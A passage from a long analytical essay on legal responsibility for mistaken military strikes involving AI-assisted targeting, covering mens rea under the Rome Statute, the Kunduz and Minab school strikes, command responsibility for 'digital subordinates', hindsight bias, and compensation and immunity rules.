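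Where a victim's status was doubtful, the Galić judgment requires prosecutors to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant. At trial, the doubt that is supposed to protect a potential target before an attack therefore helps the person who fired. A supervisor might violate a strict reading of the rule on doubt and still be acquitted because a reasonable person could have made the same identification.

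Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness should be enough everywhere. Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) that including recklessness would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-assisted attack. The legal scholar Jens Ohlin has proposed a separate offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime, which would let courts distinguish such a person from someone who kills civilians on purpose.

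The main difficulty is that the definition in the Galić judgment would cover every officer who fires at an uncertain track, even one who is right to fire. A fair offence would have to require an *unjustified* risk, and courts would need some idea of how much risk is acceptable. States have not agreed on what error rate would make an autonomous weapon unlawful (Bo 2025, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*).

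With that condition added, the case for punishing recklessness is strong. Under the ICC's reading of article 30, this war crime requires the supervisor to know that the driver is a civilian, and suspecting it is not enough. Even the supervisor who suspected that the bakery van was mislabelled and approved the strike anyway has therefore probably committed no war crime.

National law can also punish carelessness as dereliction of duty. Just Security cites article 92 of the US military code, which makes this an offence for uniformed personnel. Prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They do not have to prove that the accused meant to hit a civilian, but a conviction would be for neglecting the duty rather than for the killing.

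Supervisors on the loop raise a further problem because they may have done nothing. The Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* discusses whether it is a war crime to fail to stop a weapon that was programmed to attack tanks but attacks a bus full of civilians. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the law seems to treat an omission as equivalent to an act only for crimes defined by a result, such as a death. The protocol's version of the crime requires such a result, but the Rome Statute's version prohibits the conduct of directing an attack, so it may not cover a supervisor who watched the weapon fire and did not stop it.

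### Honest mistakes

A *mistake of fact* is a false belief about the situation, such as believing that a civilian car is a military vehicle. Under article 32 of the Rome Statute, it excludes responsibility if the accused therefore lacked the required intent or knowledge. Coco explains that the mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable. English criminal courts apply the same rule to self-defence.

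The mistake must also concern something that matters to the crime. Someone who means to kill one civilian and kills another by mistake still intended to attack a civilian.

Automation bias strengthens this defence. Coco notes that an operator who never doubts the system may not even be reckless, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. A court could convict such an operator only of an offence of negligence. A command could therefore protect its staff from prosecution by never telling them how often the system is wrong.

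One proposed remedy is to treat *wilful blindness* as knowledge. A wilfully blind person realises that something is very probably true and avoids confirming it so that they can deny knowing it. Coco reports that no ICC decision has yet adopted this reading. Even if one did, prosecutors might still be unable to prove that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack.

In the autumn of 1944, General Lothar Rendulic's German army was retreating through Finnmark in northern Norway. Rendulic feared Soviet forces would pursue him, so he removed the population and had his troops destroy their homes and anything else an advancing army could use. The pursuit did not come. In the Hostages case of 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge, though it convicted him of other crimes. The tribunal said it had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the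 defendant at the time".

Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. Besides honesty, the tribunal required facts that would justify the action after considering "all the factors and existing possibilities", though people often cite the rule as if only honesty mattered. A commander who looked at none of those factors would find it harder to rely on the rule. In Parfit's terms, the test under article 32 is whether the act was wrong given what the accused believed, while the Rendulic rule is closer to a test of whether it was wrong given the evidence.

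### The Kunduz airstrike

On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan, which then got stuck on a sandbank in a river. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base nearby, feared an attack on it. American jets sent infrared video in which the people around the tankers appeared as dots. An Afghan informant told Klein's staff by telephone that these people were all insurgents, and the staff checked this with him at least seven times. The pilots suggested flying low to scatter the crowd. Klein refused and, early the next morning, ordered them to bomb the tankers. Many of those who died were villagers who had come to collect fuel. Some estimates of the death toll exceed 100.

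No AI system advised Klein, but his position resembled that of a supervisor today, because he had a picture he could not interpret by himself and a source that told him what it showed. The seven checks added little evidence about whether civilians were present, because the same man gave every answer. They are much better evidence of Klein's state of mind, since a commander who did not care about the presence of civilians would have had no reason to keep asking.

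In April 2010 Germany's Federal Prosecutor General closed the investigation without bringing charges because of Klein's state of mind. The relevant German offence required the attacker to be certain that the attack would cause disproportionate civilian harm, and the prosecutor found that Klein had believed only insurgents were there.

Abdul Hanan, who lost two young sons in the strike, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the investigation had been inadequate. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court unanimously rejected the complaint. It ruled only on whether Germany had investigated properly, not on whether the strike was lawful. The judges gave weight to the radio recordings and the thermal images from the jets, which investigators had secured early and which supported the prosecutor's conclusions about what Klein believed.

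The refusal of the low pass shows how much the required mental state matters. A low pass would have taken a few minutes and might have saved most of the villagers, though the insurgents could also have escaped. Under an offence of negligent killing in war, the refusal would have been central to the case. Under the offence that the prosecutor considered, it was relevant mainly as evidence of whether Klein knew that civilians were present, and the informant's answers suggested that Klein did not.

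### A thousand approvals

Suppose a supervisor knows that one in ten of a targeting system's recommendations is wrong, and approves a thousand of them, each of which kills one person. On average, 100 people will be wrongly killed. If the errors are independent, the number will very probably be between 80 and 120, and the chance that nobody is wrongly killed is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Yet for each approval, the supervisor correctly believes that the target is 90 per cent likely to be genuine.

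A prosecutor could argue for intent as follows:

1. A person who is aware that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events intends it.
2. The supervisor is aware that the thousand approvals will kill about 100 people wrongfully.
3. The supervisor therefore intends about 100 wrongful killings.

The argument relies on the supervisor's knowledge about the series of attacks as a whole to prove intent in individual attacks. But prosecutors normally charge a person with particular attacks, and the supervisor is not aware in any particular attack that the victim is a civilian. Similarly, someone with one raffle ticket can expect it to lose while being certain that some ticket will win.

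It would also be odd if a finding of intent depended on how the command divided the work. If a thousand supervisors approved one recommendation each, just as many people would die, but each supervisor would have taken only a 10 per cent risk of killing wrongfully. Nobody would say that any of them intended 100 deaths. A single supervisor who approves all thousand takes that risk many more times, which can make them much more blameworthy, but it does not mean they intended the deaths.

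The prosecutor could reply that the thousand strikes form a single attack. The Galić judgment gives this some support, noting that the tribunal had defined an attack as a "course of conduct" involving acts of violence. But the Rome Statute also requires that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack. If someone told the supervisor which 100 recommendations were wrong and the supervisor then rejected them, that would be good evidence that killing civilians was not part of the plan. A supervisor who approved them anyway would plainly have that intent.

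Prosecutors might instead argue that the system is too inaccurate to distinguish civilians from fighters. The Yugoslav tribunal has inferred an intention to attack civilians from the choice of weapon. In the Martić case, which the Galić judgment cites, it relied partly on the inaccuracy of the cluster-warhead rocket that the accused had used against Zagreb. There were no military targets near where it landed, and he had said that he intended to attack the city. A system that is right nine times in ten is very different from that rocket, but it would be hard to avoid the same inference about a supervisor who used a system knowing that its error rate was 90%.

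Whether the supervisor is reckless depends on what else they could have done. If the recommendations concern incoming missiles and there is no time for another check, acting at 90 per cent may be justified, and therefore not reckless. If they concern men asleep at home who threaten nobody that night, and an hour's check would expose half the errors, the supervisor could prevent about 50 wrongful deaths by making it. A supervisor who knows this and can defer targets, but approves all thousand without the check, is reckless.

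So in the puzzle the supervisor did not act with intent, and was reckless only if they passed up a feasible check or the stakes did not justify a 10 per cent risk. The total of 100 deaths still matters in judging whoever designed the process. A commander who adopts a system with a known error rate and orders a thousand strikes can compare that policy's expected deaths with those of a slower one, and so has less excuse than a supervisor who sees one target at a time.

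Bo's work suggests that prosecutors will rarely have such a clear case. In her 2021 article, she concludes that even recklessness would often be impossible to prove when people work with AI, because the system changes what its operators can perceive and foresee. The supervisor in the puzzle knows the error rate, but a real one may have heard only that the system is "highly accurate", or may know a rate from tests that did not resemble the current war. In her 2025 article, Bo expects courts to focus more on whether the accused could foresee and understand the risk, but notes that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

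Bo responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who takes the opposing view that mistaken killings by machines are non-criminal accidents, like those that already happen in war. A soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. On this view, an accountability gap is a reason to object to autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap when people fight without them. Heller expects the machines to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

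Heller is right that a death can be wrongful without being anyone's crime. But the missile example assumes that the soldier did not suspect a malfunction, whereas the supervisor in the puzzle expects about 100 errors. Bo also replies that militaries publish too little about human errors to allow the comparison that Heller's argument requires, and that calling something a "mistake" can hide failures throughout the targeting process. Her reply supports investigating those failures, but it doesn't show that whoever gave final approval committed a crime. Bo herself warns that courts may wrongly concentrate responsibility on operators.

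### Why a machine is not a subordinate

Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit. The commander must have had effective control over the subordinates, must have known or "should have known" of the crimes, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Because "should have known" is close to negligence, some lawyers hope to use this rule where intent is impossible to prove.

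*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to test and monitor the software much as they train and supervise soldiers, and could be convicted if they should have known that it would select unlawful targets. Scharf and Bazzy would extend this duty to operators, developers and procurement officers, who each control part of the system's behavior.

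Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues against treating weapons as a commander's subordinates. Command is a relationship between people. A commander can withdraw a drone from the battlefield or limit where it operates, but the same is true of any weapon, including a howitzer, which nobody considers a subordinate. Training a soldier relies on the soldier's common sense and basic morality, which a weapon lacks. The commander also has a duty to punish offenders or report them for prosecution, which is impossible to carry out against software.

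Spadaro's most important objection is that a commander's liability depends on someone else's crime, and a machine cannot commit one because it lacks the required intent or knowledge. Other scholars, including Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, reply that the prohibited act is enough, since a commander can be liable even when the subordinate has an excuse such as insanity. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the mental element of any crime.

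Scharf and Bazzy concede that AI has no intent, and say the duty to discipline should apply to people instead. That concession makes "digital subordinate" little more than a name for a duty to control one's equipment. That duty is sensible, and legislators could make breaching it an offence. Doing so openly would be better than convicting a procurement officer under a rule designed for commanders whose troops commit atrocities.

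Supervisors themselves are the commander's subordinates, so if one knowingly approves the killing of civilians and the commander ignores it, article 28 applies as usual. If the supervisor made an honest mistake, there is generally no crime for which the commander could be liable. The rule is therefore least useful after an unintended killing, which is when people most often propose it.

### What logs can prove

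A log of what the screen showed can prove that evidence against the recommendation was available, but it is weaker proof that the supervisor took it in. The tapes from the *Vincennes* established that the airliner was climbing, but not what the petty officer thought he saw on his console.

Records of many decisions can reveal more than the record of one. Suppose a careful reviewer would catch half of the errors in the puzzle, and so reject about 50 recommendations in a thousand. If the log shows no rejections, the supervisor was almost certainly not checking that carefully. If it also shows that the supervisor had opened a report giving the error rate, prosecutors have much of what they need to prove recklessness, though they must still show that better checks were feasible.

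In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo says that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, although a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime. A supervisor who skips a check may have suspected what it would reveal or may have trusted the system, and only the first explanation supports a charge of intent. Messages to colleagues, or a habit of skipping checks only for the most doubtful targets, could help a court decide which is true.

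Scharf and Bazzy say that "black box" data would also provide an objective account of an AI's internal operations. Where such an account is impossible, its absence matters most in a case against a developer, because the court may need to know why the system failed.

Coco mentions a proposal to make operators fully explain why they approved a recommendation. An explanation written before the strike is better evidence of what the operator believed than testimony given two years later by someone facing prison. The requirement is practical for planned strikes but not in a 40-second emergency, and the explanations lose their value if supervisors paste in the same sentence every time.

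### Judging without hindsight

When Germany ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that judges must assess a decision on the information available at the time, "and not on the basis of hindsight". The Galić judgment quotes this approvingly. The principle can also count against an accused. The tribunal found that those who planned one shelling must have expected excessive civilian casualties, even though half of the victims were soldiers.

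The principle is hard to follow. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He also told some of them how it had supposedly ended, giving different groups different endings. People rated the ending they had heard as more predictable than people who had not heard it did, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not heard it.

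Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of hindsight on judgements of negligence in 1995. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Other participants learned that the city had declined the precaution and that a flood had followed, and most of them found the city negligent. Warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference.

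A trial over a mistaken strike creates the same conditions. The judges know that the van belonged to a baker, so they notice the shop's name in the image immediately. They can pause the recording and study a frame that the supervisor saw for half a second. The log adds to the problem because it records every clue but not how hard each was to notice among the others.

Investigators could reduce the problem with a blind test in which experienced supervisors see the original screens at the original speed, mixed with screens from strikes that hit genuine targets, without being told which are which. If most of them approved the strike on the van while trying to avoid errors, the court would have good reason to doubt that the accused was negligent. If nearly all of them noticed the shop's name and stopped, the excuse that anyone could have missed it would fail, but the prosecutor would still have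 to prove that the accused had noticed it.

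## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. The building had once belonged to the military base next to it, and American records apparently still listed it as a military site. It had stood in the same place for years, so nobody had to identify it in 40 seconds.

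The Associated Press reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40, and when the news reached the school, staff called parents and asked them to fetch their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son, drove to a supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

A UN fact-finding mission places the strike between 10.30 and 11.30. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission found that one munition hit the lower floor and, shortly afterwards, another hit the upper floor, where children had moved. AP could not confirm how many munitions hit the school, and Just Security counts three on the whole compound. If the missiles were in the air at the same time, nobody could have called off the next one after seeing the first land.

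Counts of the dead differ. The UN mission gives at least 156, Iranian state media reported 168, and *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026), gives at least 175. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, puts the toll between 157 and 168. Its list of names is the firmest basis for a minimum. The list identifies 157 of the dead: 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff members.

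The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it fired the missiles is strong. Weapons specialists identified a Tomahawk in video of the attack, and Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, notes that Iran is not known to have any. By 11 March a military investigation had provisionally reached the same conclusion, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). President Trump first blamed Iran and has since said both "mistakes are made" and "I don't think it was us".

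### How a school stayed on a target list

Much of what the public knows about the error comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a commentary hostile to the Trump administration, summarises the investigation. By 2017 new walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

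In 2019 an American analyst noticed these changes and recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main military intelligence database. A US official gave AP a similar account, saying that one analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier and that the people who developed the target did not know. The Decoder summarises a Los Angeles Times report that also blames a missed note and unconnected systems. This is the best-supported part of the story, although the three news organisations may have relied on some of the same officials.

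Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the checks such a site would normally go through. It would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one selected in advance. The compound was probably on a list that the United States had built over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers would look at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If anyone in this process had identified the building as a school, they would have taken it off the list. An internet search could have been enough to identify it, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

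The database may also have contained a more general warning. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the claim, relays it in *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026). "Bypassed" could mean anything from closing a message unread to signing a waiver after a discussion.

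Fewer people were available to catch the mistake than a year or two earlier. Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff working to reduce civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 across the department. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the "no strike" lists. But he also said the list was well known to be out of date while he worked there. The error had gone uncorrected for years under larger staffs, so the cuts did not cause it, but they removed some of the people most likely to correct it.

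Bloomberg reported that after an order in late February for an extensive assault, staff had far less time than in earlier wars to finalise the 1,000 or more targets for the first day. It also reported that they used Maven to do in minutes work that had once taken hours.

### The dispute over AI

In March, former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images and failed to find or record public information about the school. Albergotti wrote that AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake because it can take in far more information than people. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, but this was a fixed site already on file.

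By September, according to Bloomberg, the investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab file. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because people can rely too much on software that works as its maker intended. If Maven had no function for detecting stale records, the lack of an alert was no evidence that the record was current. Staff who were reassured by it showed automation bias.

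According to Albergotti, computer-vision software could compare new and old images of a site in great detail, but reviewers would normally request that comparison only after noticing an anomaly. If the same reviewers were counting on software to point out anomalies, neither they nor the software would start looking for them.

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. Erfan treats this as a repair of the gap that investigators identified. The change suggests that such a check was technically possible earlier, but it does not prove that Palantir had promised one or been careless in leaving it out. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making repairs.

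Crootof, writing in April, blames the Pentagon and points to earlier mistakes. An American strike killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, and another killed ten civilians there in 2021. The 2015 strike happened before Project Maven existed, so the military could make catastrophic errors without AI. AI may still have made the Minab error more likely. To find out, investigators would have to compare how many outdated entries reviewers caught when they had hours for each target with how many they caught when they used Maven and had minutes. Nobody has published such a comparison.

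It is also uncertain how the school got onto that day's list. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If Albergotti's sources are right, the compound was on file long before that, and the software could only have ranked it or suggested it again.

### What the UN mission found

The strike was investigated by a mission that the UN Human Rights Council had created in 2022 to examine Iran's crackdown on protesters. The mission interviewed 73 people, studied satellite images, videos and munitions, and published its report (A/HRC/63/61) on 17 September 2026. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same finding about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, which Central Command denies carrying out.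 American officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information and meetings, according to Lotz (2026), in *UN report*.

The mission found that direct hits on the centre of the school showed it was "the intended point of impact", which ruled out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base. It also found that the attackers could easily have learned what the building was, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that it was military. The mission thought the most likely explanation was reliance on outdated intelligence. It described the failure to verify as "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States had acted "wilfully", in the sense that includes recklessness.

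Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) also treats the strike on the building as deliberate, but as a mistake about what the building was. It argues that the rule of proportionality does not apply, because attackers who believe a site is purely military expect no civilian harm that they could weigh. In its view, they almost certainly violated the duty to take precautions, which the United States accepts as customary law. Human Rights Watch had likewise concluded in March that the use of old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

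Showing that this violation was also a war crime is harder. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. One difficulty is the word "indiscriminate", which in law usually describes attacks that are not aimed at a specific military objective. These missiles were aimed at a specific building that the attackers apparently believed was military. The mission can reply that precise aim is no defence for attackers who failed to check what the building was, but this reply works only if they realised they might be wrong.

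The mission also attributes recklessness to "the US" rather than to any individual. In 2019 an analyst knew that the building was a school, and in 2026 somebody approved a missile strike on it. The case for a war crime would be very strong if the person who approved the strike had also known about the school, but the reporting suggests that they were different people and that the information never passed between them. It may be fair to judge a state by everything its officials knew, because a state has a duty to pass information between its offices. A criminal court, however, would have to find at least one individual who was aware of the risk, and even that would not be enough under the International Criminal Court's reading of intent and knowledge.

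The legal scholars Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum (2026) discuss whether the United States broke the law separately from what should follow if it did. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, published in November, examines the available evidence on whether the strike violated humanitarian law. A second article, *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, addresses American accountability.

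The introduction to Boothby's (2026) *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, which sets out questions for the Pentagon's investigators, also raises the question of why Iran would put a school beside a military facility. Iranian officials who did so exposed the pupils to stray missiles and blast, and they should answer for that. But that exposure is not why the school was hit, since the missiles struck the building they were aimed at. The attacker owed the children a duty to check the target, and an Iranian failure would not cancel that duty.

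### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon opened its formal investigation in March. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, The Jerusalem Post, summarising CNN's reporting). Much of the work was complete by the summer. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth had said the findings would come out "when the appropriate time is right".

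In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report on the strike before the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) repeats this and adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. The report does not appear to have come out since. The accounts based on officials close to the investigation mention no disciplinary action, though the military could have disciplined people privately.

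The delay is unusual. After the 2021 strike in Kabul, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details within a month. Officials wrong the families in Minab again if they withhold an explanation for the sake of an election, even if everyone who approved the strike turns out to be blameless.

The Jerusalem Post calls the investigation independent, but AP reports that Central Command commissioned it and was reviewing its findings. Central Command also ran the campaign and maintains the target list. Its investigators could still produce an honest account, as Admiral Fogarty largely did on the *Vincennes*, but they may find it easier to document an analyst's mistake than a commander's.

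### The analyst and the keepers of the database

The analyst is the only American official publicly known to have recognised the school before the strike. An analyst whose job includes reporting such changes has a duty to guard against deaths like these, and can fairly be asked where the note went and why it went no further. No public evidence supports blaming the analyst, which would require showing that the analyst knew the note would not reach the target database and had a practical way to tell the people who ran it. If the rules told analysts to use the system where the analyst left the note, the analyst did the job. It is not known whether anyone read the note or whether the analyst raised the matter elsewhere.

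The note could lead to unfair treatment of the analyst, because it gives investigators a date and an author, while everyone else who looked at the compound and noticed nothing left no such record. If a command disciplined the analyst merely because the note proves somebody knew, other analysts would learn to write less down.

Whoever was responsible for the database entry is more open to blame. Their duty to keep it accurate continued for about nine years after the walls went up, and the entry was wrong that whole time. But a wrong entry does not by itself establish negligence, since a database covering thousands of sites will contain errors even under the best management. Investigators would need to know how often the rules required each entry to be reviewed, whether this one was overdue, and whether the managers had asked for staff and been refused.

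If CNN's report is right, the warnings partly favour the database's managers, because the managers had told users that the data was old. CNN also reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. It could matter a great deal to the managers' defence who ordered the delay and why, and which officials left the analyst's system unconnected to the database, since that decision put every similar correction at risk.

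### The reviewer and the commander

A reviewer who approved the target in the last two days before the strike is responsible for the deaths if a refusal would have removed the building from the list. Whether the reviewer is to blame depends heavily on the image they saw. In an image from before the building was converted into a school, the site would have looked like part of a base. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it. Such a reviewer resembles the supervisor misled by a hidden fault.

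If the reviewer had an image from 2018 or later, the playground was visible, and missing it looks more like negligence. Investigators should still find out how long the reviewer had, whether other trained reviewers notice the markings in that time, and whether the software let the reviewer defer a doubtful target. The public does not know which image was on the screen, or even whether the final review took place.

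The commander who approved the strike must answer for it under every theory of responsibility discussed earlier. Blame depends on what the commander knew about the warnings. A commander did not need to suspect the school in particular to see the danger in a general warning that Iranian target data was old. However, a commander who saw the same message on hundreds of entries might have stopped paying attention to it.

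Suppose that every entry was correct when last checked, and that each year one building in a hundred passes from military to civilian use. After nine years, about 9 per cent of the entries would be wrong. Suppose also that destroying one more building on the base would save two lives on average, while hitting a civilian building by mistake would kill 50 people. A strike would then be justified only if the building were more than about 96 per cent likely to be military (50 / 52), but an unchecked entry would be only 91 per cent likely to be right. These figures are invented, but they show how a commander could take an unjustified risk without any reason to doubt a particular target.

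The commander's best defence is that surprise mattered. Spreading 1,000 strikes over a week gives the enemy time to move its missiles and commanders, and some of those missiles would then kill people. That may justify a fast opening day, but a building cannot move, and leaving one out would hardly have weakened an attack that hit at least five buildings in the compound. The fixed sites could also have been rechecked before the attack began.

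If the commander read the warnings, knew staff could recheck the sites, and waived the check to keep to the schedule, that is strong evidence of recklessness. If a subordinate closed the warnings and told the commander that every target was verified, the commander may have a good excuse. The public accounts do not name the commanders or explain what they were told.

### The people who set the pace and the staffing

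Responsibility for the staff cuts is the easiest to trace, because Hegseth ordered them. A defence secretary has a duty to guard against his forces killing civilians, and removing most of the people who specialise in preventing this foreseeably raises the risk. He therefore has to answer for the cuts and for any part they played in the deaths.

That last condition matters because checking 1,000 targets at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. Central Command's old team of ten could have done this in roughly 17 hours each, while the one remaining official would have needed more than four working weeks. The larger team could therefore have looked at the school, but it is uncertain whether anyone would have asked it to, or whether it would have used recent images. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The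 official's opinion is informed, but it is not evidence of how the team had handled earlier target lists.

To blame Hegseth for these deaths under the tracing principle, investigators would also have to show that the cuts were culpable when he made them. If advisers had told him that nobody would be left to check for schools, and he went ahead without providing a substitute, that would be strong evidence. He might answer that he expected Maven to do the checking. He would then have to say who told him it could and what tests supported the claim, since Palantir denies that its software was supposed to find defects in the intelligence.

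Whoever set the number of strikes for the first day is in a similar position. They are to blame if they knew staff could not verify the list in time and neither shortened it nor delayed the strikes on fixed targets. The public record does not show who set the number, whether anyone asked for more time, or what answer they received.

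## Compensation, discipline and immunity where no one is punished

Even if prosecutors never charge anyone over the school in Minab, the United States could pay the families. It paid families after Iran Air Flight 655 without admitting legal liability. Legal systems have several ways to make someone pay for a death without punishing anyone, but they also have rules that prevent many bereaved families from claiming anything.

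### Paying without proof of personal fault

| Arrangement | Who pays | Whom it protects | Does it follow responsibility or blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The maker of a defective product, or whoever runs a very dangerous activity | A careful supervisor, since the claim goes to someone else | Responsibility |
| Employer's liability for staff | The employer | The employee, in practice | The employee's blame; the employer need not be at fault |
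| State responsibility | The state | Individual officials | Responsibility, but only if the state broke the law |
| *Ex gratia* payment | The state, if it chooses to | The state, which admits no liability | Neither |
| American combat immunity | Nobody, by order of a court | The government, its staff and sometimes its contractors | Neither |

Under *strict liability*, people must pay for harm they caused even if they took every reasonable care. Courts apply it to a limited set of activities, such as blasting with explosives, and in many countries to the sale of defective products. From 9 December 2026, European Union countries must apply a directive that expressly counts software as a product. The victim must still prove a defect, which is difficult with detection software because people expect it to make some errors. For example, a classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of airliners may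 be within the error rate its maker promised.

An employer is *vicariously liable* for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. This liability arises only if a member of staff was at fault. Companies sometimes try to avoid it by arguing that the person at fault was a contractor. CalMatters' *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (2026) reported that an arbitrator had rejected that argument and held Uber liable for a driver's negligence.

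Vicarious liability does not help the family when the supervisor took proper care. A hospital pays if its radiologist carelessly misses a tumour, but not if the radiologist was careful and a hidden software fault misled them, because the hospital then has no employee's negligence to answer for. The family must look for negligence by someone else, perhaps an engineer who found the fault and kept quiet.

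A state must make reparation when it breaks international law. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and a Hague Convention of 1907 that binds the United States contains a nearly identical rule. A claimant therefore must show that the state broke the law, but need not identify which officer was at fault.

Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, identifies two weaknesses in this system. If an attack that kills a civilian violated no international right, the attacking state owes no remedy. Also, while human rights and investment law let the injured person bring the claim and receive the money, claims under the laws of war usually pass between governments. The families in Minab would therefore depend on Iran to press their case. Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation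 for Civilians*, add that civilians often receive nothing even when the state acted unlawfully.

An *ex gratia* payment is one that a government makes voluntarily, without accepting that it owes anything. For people whose relatives die in American combat operations, such a payment is usually the only realistic source of money, because they cannot get compensation through the courts.

### Why American courts rarely hear claims over combat

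The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows people to sue the United States for the negligence of its employees. Its exceptions include claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war and claims that arise in a foreign country.

Relatives of people who died on Flight 655 sued both the United States and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against the government, holding that the combat exception applies even if the military chose its target negligently or the crew misidentified it. The court also dismissed the claims against the companies, reasoning that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people at whom authorised force is directed. Courts have since disagreed about how far contractors share this protection.

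Suing the supervisor personally does not solve this problem. Since 1988, federal law has converted a claim against a government employee for negligence at work into a claim against the government. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Smith* (1991) that the employee remains protected even when one of the exceptions defeats the claim against the government. The military can settle some claims itself under the Foreign Claims Act, but that law excludes deaths in combat.

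These rules apply regardless of how the supervisor behaved. A court would dismiss a claim over the bakery van whether the supervisor had suspected the mistake or been misled by a hidden fault. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that neither the theory nor the doctrine of tort law requires such broad immunity, and that the usual policy reasons for it are inadequate.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

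On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone struck a Toyota in Kabul and killed three men and seven children. One of the men, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. According to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021), the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, investigated the strike and attributed the deaths to a series of errors, including a failure to notice a child just before the strike. He found no criminal negligence.

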